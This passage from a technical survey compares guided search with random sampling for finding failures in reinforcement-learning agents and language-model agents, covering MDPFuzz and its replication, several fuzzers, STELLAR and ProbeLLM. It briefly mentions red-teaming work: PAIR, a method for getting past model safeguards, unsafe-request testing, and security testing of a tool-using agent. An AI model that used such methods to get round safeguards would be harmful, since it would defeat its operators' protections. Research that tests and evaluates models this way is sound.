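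A random-sampling baseline would often be easy to add. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, an evolutionary search for scenarios in which several self-driving cars affect one another's plans. On an urban map, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest, another evolutionary method, found 30 of 4 types. EVITA creates its first ten scenarios at random and checks that each is valid. Repeating that step until the budget ran out would have shown how many of the 53 collisions could be found without guided search.

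## Reinforcement-learning agents: fuzzers compared with random testing

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced one of the two fuzzers that AIProbe outperformed, also without comparing it with random testing. Other researchers have since made that comparison and tested whether the fuzzer's most elaborate component helps. MDPFuzz is designed for agents whose task is a Markov decision process, meaning that the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. Most of these agents, such as simulated robots and self-driving cars, learned their task by reinforcement learning.

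### How MDPFuzz chooses configurations

A configuration here is the state in which the environment starts. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, it is a list of 15 terrain pieces, each of which is flat, a pit, steps or a stump. That allows 4¹⁵ courses, or about a billion. The search works like this:

1. Draw a batch of configurations at random, run the agent on each and put them in a pool, along with the total reward the agent earned.
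2. Estimate the *sensitivity* of each configuration in the pool. To do this, change it slightly, run the agent again and divide the change in reward by the size of the change.
3. Pick a configuration from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity, mutate it and run the agent on the result.
4. If the agent fails, record the new configuration. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the agent earned less reward than on the original configuration, or if the run went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
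5. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

MDPFuzz uses reward as the fitness, since a run that earns unusually little has probably gone badly. It favors configurations where small changes make a big difference, picking each one in proportion to its sensitivity. If three configurations have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, it picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

The coverage model decides what counts as unfamiliar. For a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, it calculates the density

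*p*(*s*₀) × [*p*(*s*₀, *s*₁) / *p*(*s*₀)] × … × [*p*(*s*ₘ₋₁, *s*ₘ) / *p*(*s*ₘ₋₁)].

Each bracketed term estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. The estimates come from two Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions fitted to earlier runs. One model describes single states and the other pairs of successive states. If the density is below a threshold, MDPFuzz keeps the configuration and updates both models, so that similar runs receive a higher density later.

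This resembles coverage-guided fuzzing of ordinary programs, but with new sequences of states instead of new branches of code. It also avoids the distance calculations in adaptive random testing, which take longer as runs accumulate. Pang and colleagues needed 54 seconds to compare a run directly with 1,000 earlier ones, while the coverage model took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs.

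### An ablation that kept the cost

Pang and colleagues tested the coverage model with an *ablation*, which runs the same method with one component switched off. Each version ran for 12 hours on each of five agents, and MDPFuzz found far fewer failures without the coverage model. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the two versions found similar numbers of failures in the first four hours. The version without coverage then ran out of useful configurations, while the full version found another 37 failures.

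The MDPFuzz study did not include random sampling as a separate method. It reported only that the two hours of random sampling used to fill the pool had produced almost no failures, with just one for a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. MDPFuzz later made that agent fail in about 162 of 3,477 runs, a hit rate of 4.7%. This suggests that guidance helped, but one failure in a short sample gives a very imprecise estimate of random sampling's failure rate.

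Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In a game where agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the pool stored references to the game's state instead of copies. The state kept changing during play, so the pool filled with final positions, in which the agents had already collided or finished. On BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations left the terrain unchanged.

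The ablation had a problem too. The released code included a version without coverage only for BipedalWalker, and that version still calculated the densities before ignoring them. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested making them the same way. The original ablation therefore probably removed the coverage model's influence but kept its computing time. In a test with a 12-hour limit, this would leave the simpler version much less time to run the agent.

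Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and removed the unused calculations. The version without the coverage model then found more failures than the full version on three of the four tasks they tried. On those three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in 12. On the fourth, CARLA, the simulation takes up most of the time, and the coverage model still seemed to help.

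### Seven tasks with a random baseline

They then rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and compared the full fuzzer, the fuzzer without coverage, and random sampling. They kept the four original tasks and added balancing a pole on a cart, driving a taxi around a grid, and landing a spacecraft. Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, and the fuzzers used 1,000 of these to fill their pools. They repeated everything five times, or three times for CARLA.

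Both fuzzers found more failures than random sampling on six of the seven tasks. The version without coverage found at least as many as the full version on all seven. It found 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more on CARLA, so the rewrite did not reproduce the coverage model's apparent benefit there.

Counting tests instead of hours should have favored the coverage model, because its slow calculations no longer reduced the number of tests it could run. On every task except CARLA, the full version took more than twice as long as the simpler one, so it spent more time measuring coverage than running the agent.

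Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the model's two other settings, and found none that justified using it. Most of the densities were close to either zero or infinity, so the score was little help in telling a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one. A likely reason is that each density is a product of many factors. If each of 300 factors is 1.1, the product is about 3 trillion, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00000000000002.

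The ablation isolates the effect of the coverage model, but the comparison with random sampling changes several things at once. The simpler fuzzer still selects by sensitivity, keeps configurations that lower the reward, and mutates old configurations instead of drawing new ones. Any of these could explain its lead on the six tasks. A further experiment could mutate configurations picked uniformly at random from the pool, ignoring all results. If this did as well as the simpler fuzzer, the gain would come from mutation alone.

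### The tie on Lunar Lander

The seventh task, Lunar Lander, had the rarest failures. The agent has to land a spacecraft safely, and each configuration sets the horizontal and vertical force on the craft at the start. The agent fails on about 0.5% of configurations, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures, and neither fuzzer found more than that.

This is awkward for advocates of guided search, who expect guidance to help most when failures are rare. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures might be spread evenly, in which case finding one would not help a fuzzer find others. They ran the agent on four million evenly spaced configurations and found that the failures were clustered, with a dense region in one corner. A fuzzer that had found a few of them should therefore have been able to find more nearby.

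They did not determine the cause, but the design of MDPFuzz suggests one. When a configuration makes the agent fail, MDPFuzz records it in the results but doesn't add it to the pool, so the fuzzer never mutates it. The fuzzer can mutate the configuration it started from again, but only as often as that configuration's sensitivity allows. The reward may also be a poor guide if it doesn't fall steadily as a landing gets closer to a crash.

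Another experiment on the same task shows that the rarity of failures was not the obstacle. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared MDPFuzz and random sampling with MAP-Elites and Novelty Search, two methods that search for varied behavior. Both of these methods describe each landing by where the spacecraft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling at that moment. MAP-Elites divides these behaviors into a 50-by-50 grid, keeps the configuration with the lowest reward in each cell and mutates the ones it keeps. Novelty Search ignores reward and favors configurations whose behavior differs from that of earlier ones.

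They used 5,000 tests per method and ten repetitions. The table gives the change in the number of failures relative to random sampling.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random sampling, while MDPFuzz again only tied with random sampling. Novelty Search also did well, although its results varied a lot between repetitions. Searching for new behavior can therefore work, even though MDPFuzz's coverage model didn't. Novelty Search compared two hand-picked quantities relevant to landing, while MDPFuzz compared every variable at every step.

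Like adaptive random testing, a search for variety depends on a good measure of difference. On BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of measurements, such as the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body. Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random sampling with the best pair and about 20% fewer with the worst. MAP-Elites, which also uses reward, beat random sampling with all four pairs.

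The Taxi result is less settled. MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random sampling in this experiment but more in the replication, even though much the same group ran both. The mutations in this experiment changed one value by a single step, such as starting the taxi one square over, while the replication describes changing the taxi's position, the passenger's position or the destination. Mutation size alone might therefore determine whether a fuzzer beats random sampling.

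*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) found larger gains on rare failures. Its tool, Indago, trains a surrogate model on configurations in which the agent passed or failed during training, then searches for configurations in which the model predicts the agent will fail. The tests covered agents that park a car, control a walking humanoid and drive on a track. For each agent, random sampling found about one failure per 100 configurations. The Indago setting that found the most failures overall, a genetic search that starts from training failures, found 27 for parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 for driving.

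However, Indago chooses its tests using the training log, which exists before testing begins, rather than the results of earlier tests. Its success is therefore also evidence that a well-informed generator matters more than feedback. For the parking agent, replaying configurations that had caused failures late in training found 31 failures, more than any of the searches. But replaying can't uncover new failures, and it hardly worked on three other agents that had trained in easier environments. For those agents, a version of Indago that predicts how close a run will come to failure found 3, 12 and 10 failures per 100 configurations, compared with one or none for random sampling.

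Guided search has more potential to outperform random sampling when failures are rare, but the tie on Lunar Lander shows that a guided method may do no better. Guidance therefore helps most with rare failures only if it can direct the search toward them before it has found many.

### Five fuzzers and random sampling over 12 hours

These experiments limited the number of tests. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead gave random sampling and five fuzzers 12 hours each on the same hardware, with five repetitions. Besides MDPFuzz, the fuzzers were:

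- CureFuzz, which measures novelty by how badly a neural network predicts another network's response to a state. The prediction improves as states become familiar.
- G-Model, which trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data, to generate configurations that lead to unusual final states.
- SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if its states look too much like those of earlier runs.
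- QDFuzz, which applies the approach of Mazouni and colleagues and searches for configurations that produce both low reward and varied behavior.

The study used agents with fairly low failure rates so that finding failures would be a real test of the methods. On 1,000 random configurations, the agents failed 1.1% of the time on MountainCar (getting an underpowered car up a hill), 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA. Even at the lowest of these rates, random sampling needs only 271 runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. In 12 hours it made about 627,000 runs on MountainCar, 445,000 on BipedalWalker and 2,400 on CARLA. The study therefore compares how many failures each method finds when failures are easy to find, and provides little evidence about how well the methods find a first failure when failures are very rare.

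Kang and colleagues don't specify whether they ran MDPFuzz with its coverage model on. They say they used the updated version because the replication found that simpler heuristics often work better. The speed of the tests suggests that the coverage model was off. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran 81% as many tests as random sampling. In the replication, measuring coverage more than doubled the running time on that task, so with the model on, MDPFuzz would probably have run fewer than half as many tests as random sampling. If the model was off, this study's MDPFuzz results are for the ablated version.

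The table gives the average number of unique crashes, with the standard deviation for CARLA. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded on the same configuration. The last column shows how many groups a clustering algorithm sorted the CARLA crashes into, based on the agent's behavior.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Behavior clusters on CARLA |
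|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 ± 7 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 ± 160 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 ± 133 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 ± 18 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 ± 58 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 ± 52 | 8.4 |

Random sampling found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and more than two of them on CARLA. Many of the fuzzers' own evaluations had left out random sampling. MDPFuzz found the most crashes on average in all three environments. Random sampling ran more tests than MDPFuzz in each environment, so a larger share of MDPFuzz's tests must have failed.

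MDPFuzz's hit rate was 1.4 times that of random sampling on MountainCar, 1.8 times on BipedalWalker and 2.3 times on CARLA. Its advantage was smallest on MountainCar, where failures were rarest, which is the opposite of what advocates of guidance would predict. Three environments that also differ in many other ways can't establish a trend, but these results don't support the prediction.

Some of the low counts are partly due to fuzzers stopping early. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard configurations from their pools aggressively, and both ran out before the 12-hour limit on MountainCar and BipedalWalker. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 configurations and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repetition, so it may have retired each configuration after a single crash. Refilling the pool with random configurations would have let it continue. CureFuzz's public code, soarsmu's *CureFuzz*,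 builds on the original MDPFuzz repository, so anyone using it should check for the errors found there.

### How secure MDPFuzz's lead is

MDPFuzz clearly beat random sampling only on BipedalWalker, where it found 49% more crashes and the results varied little between repetitions. On MountainCar it found 2% more, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On CARLA it found 85% more on average, but its five runs differed so much that a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from about 65 fewer crashes than random sampling to 333 more. G-Model's lead on CARLA was much smaller but more consistent. It did far worse than random sampling in the other two environments, where a test takes about a tenth of a second or less, compared with about 18 seconds on CARLA, so the time spent training a generator could have gone to a great many tests.

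Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz was significantly better than every other method, but they give one ranking for all three environments together. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five paired runs per environment, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which occurs when one method wins all five. No difference within a single environment could therefore reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

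The definition of a unique crash is a bigger problem. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they differ in the starting configuration or the path the agent took. Two cars that hit the same wall from starting points a few centimeters apart count as two crashes. They argue that similar crashes can have different causes, such as misjudging a distance in one case and reacting too late in the other. That is possible, but nearly every failing run counts as unique under this definition. Random sampling's unique crashes made up 0.9%, 1.8% and 6.6% of its tests, close to the agents' earlier failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%. On MountainCar, mutations change only the car's starting position, so thousands of unique crashes may come from neighboring points on one slope.

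The cluster counts support this suspicion. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random sampling, but its crashes fell into 2.0 behavior clusters, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. Two may be the minimum the clustering can produce. The gap was smaller on BipedalWalker, with 13.0 clusters for MDPFuzz and 15.8 for random sampling, and on MountainCar every method had 2.0. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern when they plotted the failures from their replication. On CARLA and the landmark game, random sampling's failures were widely scattered, while the fuzzers' failures were concentrated in a few areas that random sampling had covered less well. A method that keeps mutating the most sensitive configurations in its pool would be expected to produce such concentrated failures. Random sampling would therefore be more useful for learning how many weaknesses an agent has,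 though a tester who wants many examples of one weakness might prefer MDPFuzz.

A repair experiment also suggests that the number of crashes a method finds is a poor measure of their value. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on crashes from each method, using the same amount of crash data each time, and then ran random sampling again for 12 hours. Random sampling found 11% fewer crashes after training on those from MDPFuzz, which had found 8,952 before the repair, and 17.5% fewer after training on those from SeqDivFuzz, which had found 85. The counts before repair differ from those in the main comparison, where MDPFuzz found 11,945, and the paper doesn't explain why. Given that discrepancy, the small difference between 11% and 17.5% doesn't justify ranking the methods, but SeqDivFuzz's 85 crashes were at least roughly as useful for this repair as a collection about 100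 times as large.

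## Language-model agents: what direct comparisons show

The fuzzers for reinforcement-learning agents could use a numerical reward to guide their search and make hundreds of thousands of runs in half a day. A tester of a language-model agent often learns only whether a run passed, and may be able to make only a few hundred runs. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to search for failures in language models. Few have compared their method with random sampling on the same testing budget, and much of the evidence concerns single answers rather than agents that act over many steps.

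### Searches over questions

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a tree search for questions that a language model gets wrong. It tests models answering questions, not agents acting. Each node of the tree is a question that the model has already answered, together with a reference answer and a verdict. The search starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong and repeats these steps:

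1. Choose between broad exploration and local refinement, each of which has its own tree.
2. Move down the chosen tree to a question worth expanding.
3. Have a language model write a new question. For broad exploration, it sees examples of the topics covered so far and must pick a different one. For local refinement, it keeps the topic and changes a detail, such as the person or place in the question.
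4. Work out the reference answer with the help of web search or Python, put the question to the model under test, and have a judge model compare the two answers.
5. Update the counts of attempts and errors for every node on the path.

The first two steps use the same rule. A node *v* with parent *u* gets the score

*p*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)),

where *N* counts the attempts made through a node, *p*(*v*) is the share of *v*'s attempts that produced an error, and β sets the weight on exploration. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has 20 attempts. A question with six errors in ten attempts scores 0.87, and one with a single error in two attempts scores 1.11. The search expands the second because it knows less about it.

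Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model got 80% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 50% of AutoDetect's and 41% of PAIR's. However, ProbeLLM was limited to 100 questions per benchmark and started from known errors, while the other two ran 200 trials of at most three rounds or refinements each. PAIR was also built for a different purpose, getting past a model's safeguards. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference point only.

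These results don't separate the effect of the tree search from that of the generator, which could search the web and run code. The choice of generator clearly matters. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average error rate rose from 31% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Some of that rise may come from wrong reference answers, which a weaker generator is more likely to write. Questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates on four of the five benchmarks, which is the best sign that feedback helps.

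Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, did include a random arm. Their method, stochastic error ascent, also tests models answering questions, not agents acting. It looks for facts that a model doesn't know among 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs:

1. Pick 40 paragraphs at random and have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each, including rephrased versions.
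2. Mark a paragraph as a source error if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
3. For each source error, retrieve the 50 paragraphs closest to it in meaning, then pick 40 at random from everything retrieved.
4. Test the model on these 40 and add any new source errors.
5. Drop a source error if the paragraphs it led to have an average error rate below 50%, then return to step 3.

A full search takes 20 rounds and 20,000 questions. In an ablation on four models, Song and colleagues took the paragraphs retrieved for their similarity to past errors and replaced them with random ones. The cumulative error rate barely rose over the 20 rounds with random paragraphs, whereas it climbed steeply before leveling off with retrieved ones. Both arms used the same question writer, so the gain came from retrieval.

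The comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. Stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, but that figure counts paragraphs for the first method and failed tasks for the second. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% for stochastic error ascent and 30% for AutoBencher.

Similarity works here because gaps in a model's knowledge cluster by topic. A model that has little information about one regional festival probably has little about others. Wikipedia paragraphs therefore have the useful measure of distance that adaptive random testing needs but often lacks.

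### Assistants that handle one request

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing agents. Working with BMW, the researchers tested in-car assistants that recommend places to go, as well as plain language models given unsafe requests. STELLAR describes each request by features such as the type of venue, its price, the amount of slang and the number of filler words. A genetic search recombines and changes these features, a language model turns them into a sentence, and a second model scores the assistant's reply.

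The random baseline chose features at random but used the same sentence writer as STELLAR and ran for the same two or three hours. The comparison is therefore close to running one generator with and without feedback. Over six runs per setting, STELLAR's hit rate averaged 2.2 times that of the best alternative on unsafe requests and 2.5 times on navigation.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and added assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. They also tried STELLAR-DS, a version that rewards requests unlike those that have already caused failures. The study covered 18 combinations of system and model, with six two-hour runs for each method. The table gives failures per run, averaged over models, for four of the five systems. The "combinations"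 method covers combinations of four features at a time and does not use test results.

| System | Random | Combinations | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models given unsafe requests | 77 | 83 | 207 | 120 |
| Navigation, open-source | 50 | 48 | 136 | 91 |
| Navigation, BMW | 125 | 122 | 196 | 147 |
| Car control, open-source | 25 | 57 | 90 | 50 |

STELLAR beat random sampling on all four systems. But on open-source car control, the combinations method, which uses no feedback, found more than twice as many failures as random sampling and slightly more than STELLAR-DS, although its failures were less varied than those from the other two methods.

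Guided search had little advantage on the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype. It did significantly better than the unguided methods only when the prototype ran on GPT-4o. Even in that case, STELLAR-DS averaged 278 failures and random sampling 281, which doesn't fit the reported significance.

These results give some support to the view that guidance helps most when failures are rare. The four systems in the table were tested in 15 settings. STELLAR's median advantage over random sampling was about fourfold in the six settings where random sampling averaged fewer than 50 failures per run, and about twofold in the other nine. BMW's prototype with GPT-5 is an exception, because random sampling found only 32 failures and the two diversity-seeking searches found slightly fewer, 31 and 29.

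All of these failures were common enough for random sampling to find. With about 900 tests per run, random sampling hit failures in roughly 2% to 31% of tests. Even at 2%, 149 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and running them takes only about 20 minutes.

Sorokin and colleagues also left out some models because they failed too often. On navigation, several small models failed in over 90% of preliminary tests. At that rate, guided search can find at most 11% more failures than random sampling in the same number of tests. As with the easy falsification benchmarks, leaving such models out removes cases where guidance isn't needed.

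The scoring may also have favored STELLAR's guided search by counting some judge errors and matters of style as failures. On navigation, GPT-4o-mini scored each reply, and the search tried to lower that score. The judge's agreement with human raters was only moderate, with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. A search that minimizes the score will tend to collect replies that the judge wrongly marks down, while random sampling encounters these errors at their normal rate. The failure threshold was also strict. A reply that is relevant and offers a next step but is very wordy scores 0.70, which counts as a failure.

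### Agents that act over many steps

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared guided and random selection of test scenarios for an agent that books and changes flights for a simulated customer. They collected 824 runs of 70 scenarios from the benchmark τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent, and replayed the records in 30 shuffled orders under different rules for choosing the next scenario. The search only decides which of the 70 scenarios to run again and creates no new configurations.

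Their rule is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance of failure. Before each run, it draws one value from every distribution, multiplies it by a score from 1 to 5 for how serious a failure would be, and picks the scenario with the highest product. The rule starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If the agent fails three of a scenario's first four runs, the average of that scenario's distribution is two thirds, so the rule will probably choose it again soon. The full version also uses features such as whether the task involves a payment to predict which untried scenarios will lead to failures.

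Each failure earned points equal to its seriousness. After 50 runs, the guided rule had 215 points, random choice had 60, and visiting the scenarios in turn had 62. A simpler rule that used only past failure rates reached 166, so feedback accounts for most of the gain.

But repeated failures in the same scenario keep earning points. A failure earns at most 5 points, so 215 points take about 43 failures, and three scenarios had enough recorded runs between them to supply that many. Visiting the scenarios in turn covered 50 different ones and earned 62 points, so the agent failed in at least 12 of them. The guided rule is clearly good at finding scenarios in which the agent often makes serious mistakes, but it may or may not find more kinds of mistake.

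*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) counts distinct failing tasks and tokens used. Its method branches a conversation with a simulated customer into several continuations, while the baseline runs each conversation straight through. On airline tasks, the method exposed failures in 40 tasks using 473,000 tokens, with one conversation per task and a branch budget of two. The baseline also exposed failures in 40 tasks, but it ran five conversations per task and used 903,000 tokens. Some of the saving may come from generating the shared opening of a conversation only once, regardless of how the method chooses its branches.

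ProbeAgent, from much the same group as ProbeLLM, goes furthest in building new environments for agents. Huang and colleagues ran it on 22 combinations of model and agent software and collected 1,244 failures from 347 environments. One failed run can contain several errors, so these numbers don't give a hit rate. The search also starts from tasks the agent has already failed. The main results concern how well the system describes failures, not whether its search beats random sampling. The system alternates between new tests based on the original tasks and follow-up tests based on recent failures, so an unguided comparison would be simple to add by leaving out the follow-ups, which would remove most of the feedback.

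### One lucky seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices a search makes. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) show how much the seed can matter. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the states it reaches and returns to them to try something new. They used it in 28 runs testing the security of a tool-using agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

In one comparison, Bhatt and colleagues ran two settings of the algorithm with the same five seeds. The settings averaged 1.8 and 4.6 alerts per run, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 6.0, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 16 alerts. They describe the effect of the seed as up to eightfold, and larger than that of the setting. The eightfold figure is imprecise because some runs had no alerts, but the conclusion holds. A single run in the second setting produced 16 alerts, and without it the other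 four average 1.75, almost the same as the first setting.

They suggest averaging over three or four seeds, but warn that this rests on a single ordering of their five seeds. Three or four would be far too few to compare these two settings. If the averages and spreads are accurate, a tester would need about 38 seeds per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six runs were enough for many of STELLAR's results only because the gaps were so large. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, STELLAR found 155 failures (standard deviation 65), while random sampling found 21 (standard deviation 6).

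Bhatt and colleagues also tried shaped rewards, which give the search extra points for signs of progress. Alerts fell from 16 to 1, and the agent's tool calls from 84 to 7. In another test, shaped rewards produced 18 alerts, none of which proved to be a real failure. The reward experiments used only one seed, the same one that had produced the 16 alerts, so the drop looks larger than it would from a typical run. Still, a badly chosen reward can mislead a search, as the deep Q-network's did on the left turn in CARLA.

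### How few studies have a random arm

The table lists what each study compared and how much testing it did.

| Study | What it tests | Compared with | Budget and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (ProbeLLM) | Answers to questions | Two earlier search methods | 100 questions per benchmark |
| Song and colleagues (stochastic error ascent) | Answers to questions | Random paragraphs; two earlier methods | 20,000 questions in the random comparison |
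| Sorokin and colleagues (STELLAR) | Replies to one request | Random features | 2 or 3 hours, 6 runs |
| Sorokin and colleagues (STELLAR-DS) | Replies and car controls | Random features | 2 hours, 6 runs |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | Multi-step agent | Random choice of scenario | 50 to 700 recorded runs, 30 replays |
| *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* | Multi-step agent | Straight conversations | Equal tokens |
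| Huang and colleagues (ProbeAgent) | Multi-step agent | No random arm in the main results | 3 runs per environment |
| Bhatt and colleagues (Go-Explore) | Multi-step agent | Other settings of the same search | Up to 3 minutes per search; 5 seeds in one comparison, mostly 1 elsewhere |

Only two of the four studies of multi-step agents compare guided search with random or independent runs on an equal budget. One chooses among existing scenarios, and the other varies what the simulated customer does. Neither searches over tool responses or the state of the environment, such as slow databases or misplaced files, so the evidence that guided search helps with such faults is indirect.

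### What changes when the agent runs on a language model

In a driving simulator, a search can change a steering angle by 0.01, and the drive will usually change only a little. Text has no equivalent small step, because adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses it, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave the task unchanged. A mutated test may therefore be no closer to failure than a fresh one, which favors random sampling.

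Some searches get around the problem by giving text a structure. STELLAR changes features instead of words, so a request for a four-star restaurant is next to a request for a 4.5-star one. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) tests agents that store memories between sessions, and changes either the question or the stored memory, never both. Because the number of possible questions is unlimited, the paper measures coverage over a finite list of changes that apply to its starting tests.

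Stochastic error ascent compares texts by meaning, which helps only when failures depend on meaning. If the report-writing agent fails on customer names with apostrophes, it will fail on "O'Brien" but not on "OBrien", even though the two are nearly identical in meaning.

Pass/fail outcomes also favor random sampling. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how agent benchmarks compare the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment with the expected ones. An agent that completes nine of ten steps gets the same failing score as one that completes none, and a narrow success gets the same passing score as an easy one. A judge model can provide a finer score, but its errors can then misdirect the search.

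The search could also be guided by the success rate over repeated attempts. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses a tree search to add distracting material to questions, favoring versions that the model answers correctly less often. Repeating a question takes little compute, but an agent would need about 200 runs on each of two configurations for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one. Counting completed steps might give a useful score with fewer runs. Song, Su and colleagues split tasks into subtasks to find where a run first went wrong, and a search could favor configurations that make the agent go wrong earlier. That would help only if early mistakes are a sign that a complete failure is near.

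Expensive agent runs make the added cost of guidance relatively small, but they also limit how many runs a search can learn from. The 142 failed runs that Song, Su and colleagues analyzed contained 3,656 turns, or about 26 per run. If choosing the next test takes one extra model call of similar length, guidance adds only about 4% to the cost of a run. When each test is a single question, writing the test can cost far more than running it. In stochastic error ascent, writing 20,000 questions cost about $28, while getting GPT-4o-mini to answer them cost 35 cents. With a budget of 200 agent runs, however, a genetic search with a population of 20 gets only ten generations. MDPFuzz used 1,000 runs just to fill its pool, which would take almost 17 hours at a minute per run.

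Failure rates vary widely, which can favor either guided search or random sampling. More than a third of the airline runs that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recorded ended in failure, so a tester picking runs at random would find the first failure after about three runs. Yet 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed. The guided rule could learn from these differences between scenarios, even though each run only passed or failed.

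The model matters as much as the task. When Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on successive OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. If agents improve in the same way, random sampling will take longer to find their failures. Guided search could then improve on it by more, but would also have fewer early failures to learn from.

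## How failure discovery grows with budget and what guidance costs

Doubling the number of random runs doubles the expected number of failures, but rarely the number of different types of failure, because the common types turn up early and later runs mostly repeat them. How quickly new types stop appearing determines how long random sampling is worth continuing and how much of the budget is worth using for guidance.

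### Why discovery slows

Suppose the report-writing agent has three defects. Under a stated random distribution, 10% of configurations contain a cut-off answer that makes it fail, 1% contain a database delay that is too long for it, and 0.1% contain a customer name with an apostrophe. No configuration triggers two defects at once. If a failure of type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of distinct types that *n* independent runs find is the sum, over all types, of the chance of finding each at least once:

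*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*].

| Runs | Chance of finding the common type (10%) | Uncommon type (1%) | Rare type (0.1%) | Expected types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 2.63 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.00 |

The first 100 runs find 1.73 failure types on average, and the next 900 add only 0.90. Failures still occur at a steady rate of 11 per 100 runs, so a tester who only counts failures won't notice that new types are appearing more slowly. A tester can expect to find 2.05 types in 200 runs and 2.31 in 400.

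### The exponential cost of new bugs

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found this pattern by running two coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. A fuzzer that generated inputs twice as fast would find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, LibFuzzer would take less than a minute to crash as many programs as it had crashed in almost six hours. But the number of machines needed to find new bugs in the same time grows exponentially. If the first additional bug takes twice as many machines, the second takes four times as many and the third eight times.

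Both results follow from the formula for *S*(*n*). Random runs will almost certainly miss a type of probability *p* while *n* is far below 1/*p*, and almost certainly find it once *n* is several times 1/*p*. Suppose there are *d* types with probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, another *d* between 1 in 200 and 1 in 400, and so on. The tester then finds about *d* more types with each doubling of the number of runs, however many runs have already been made.

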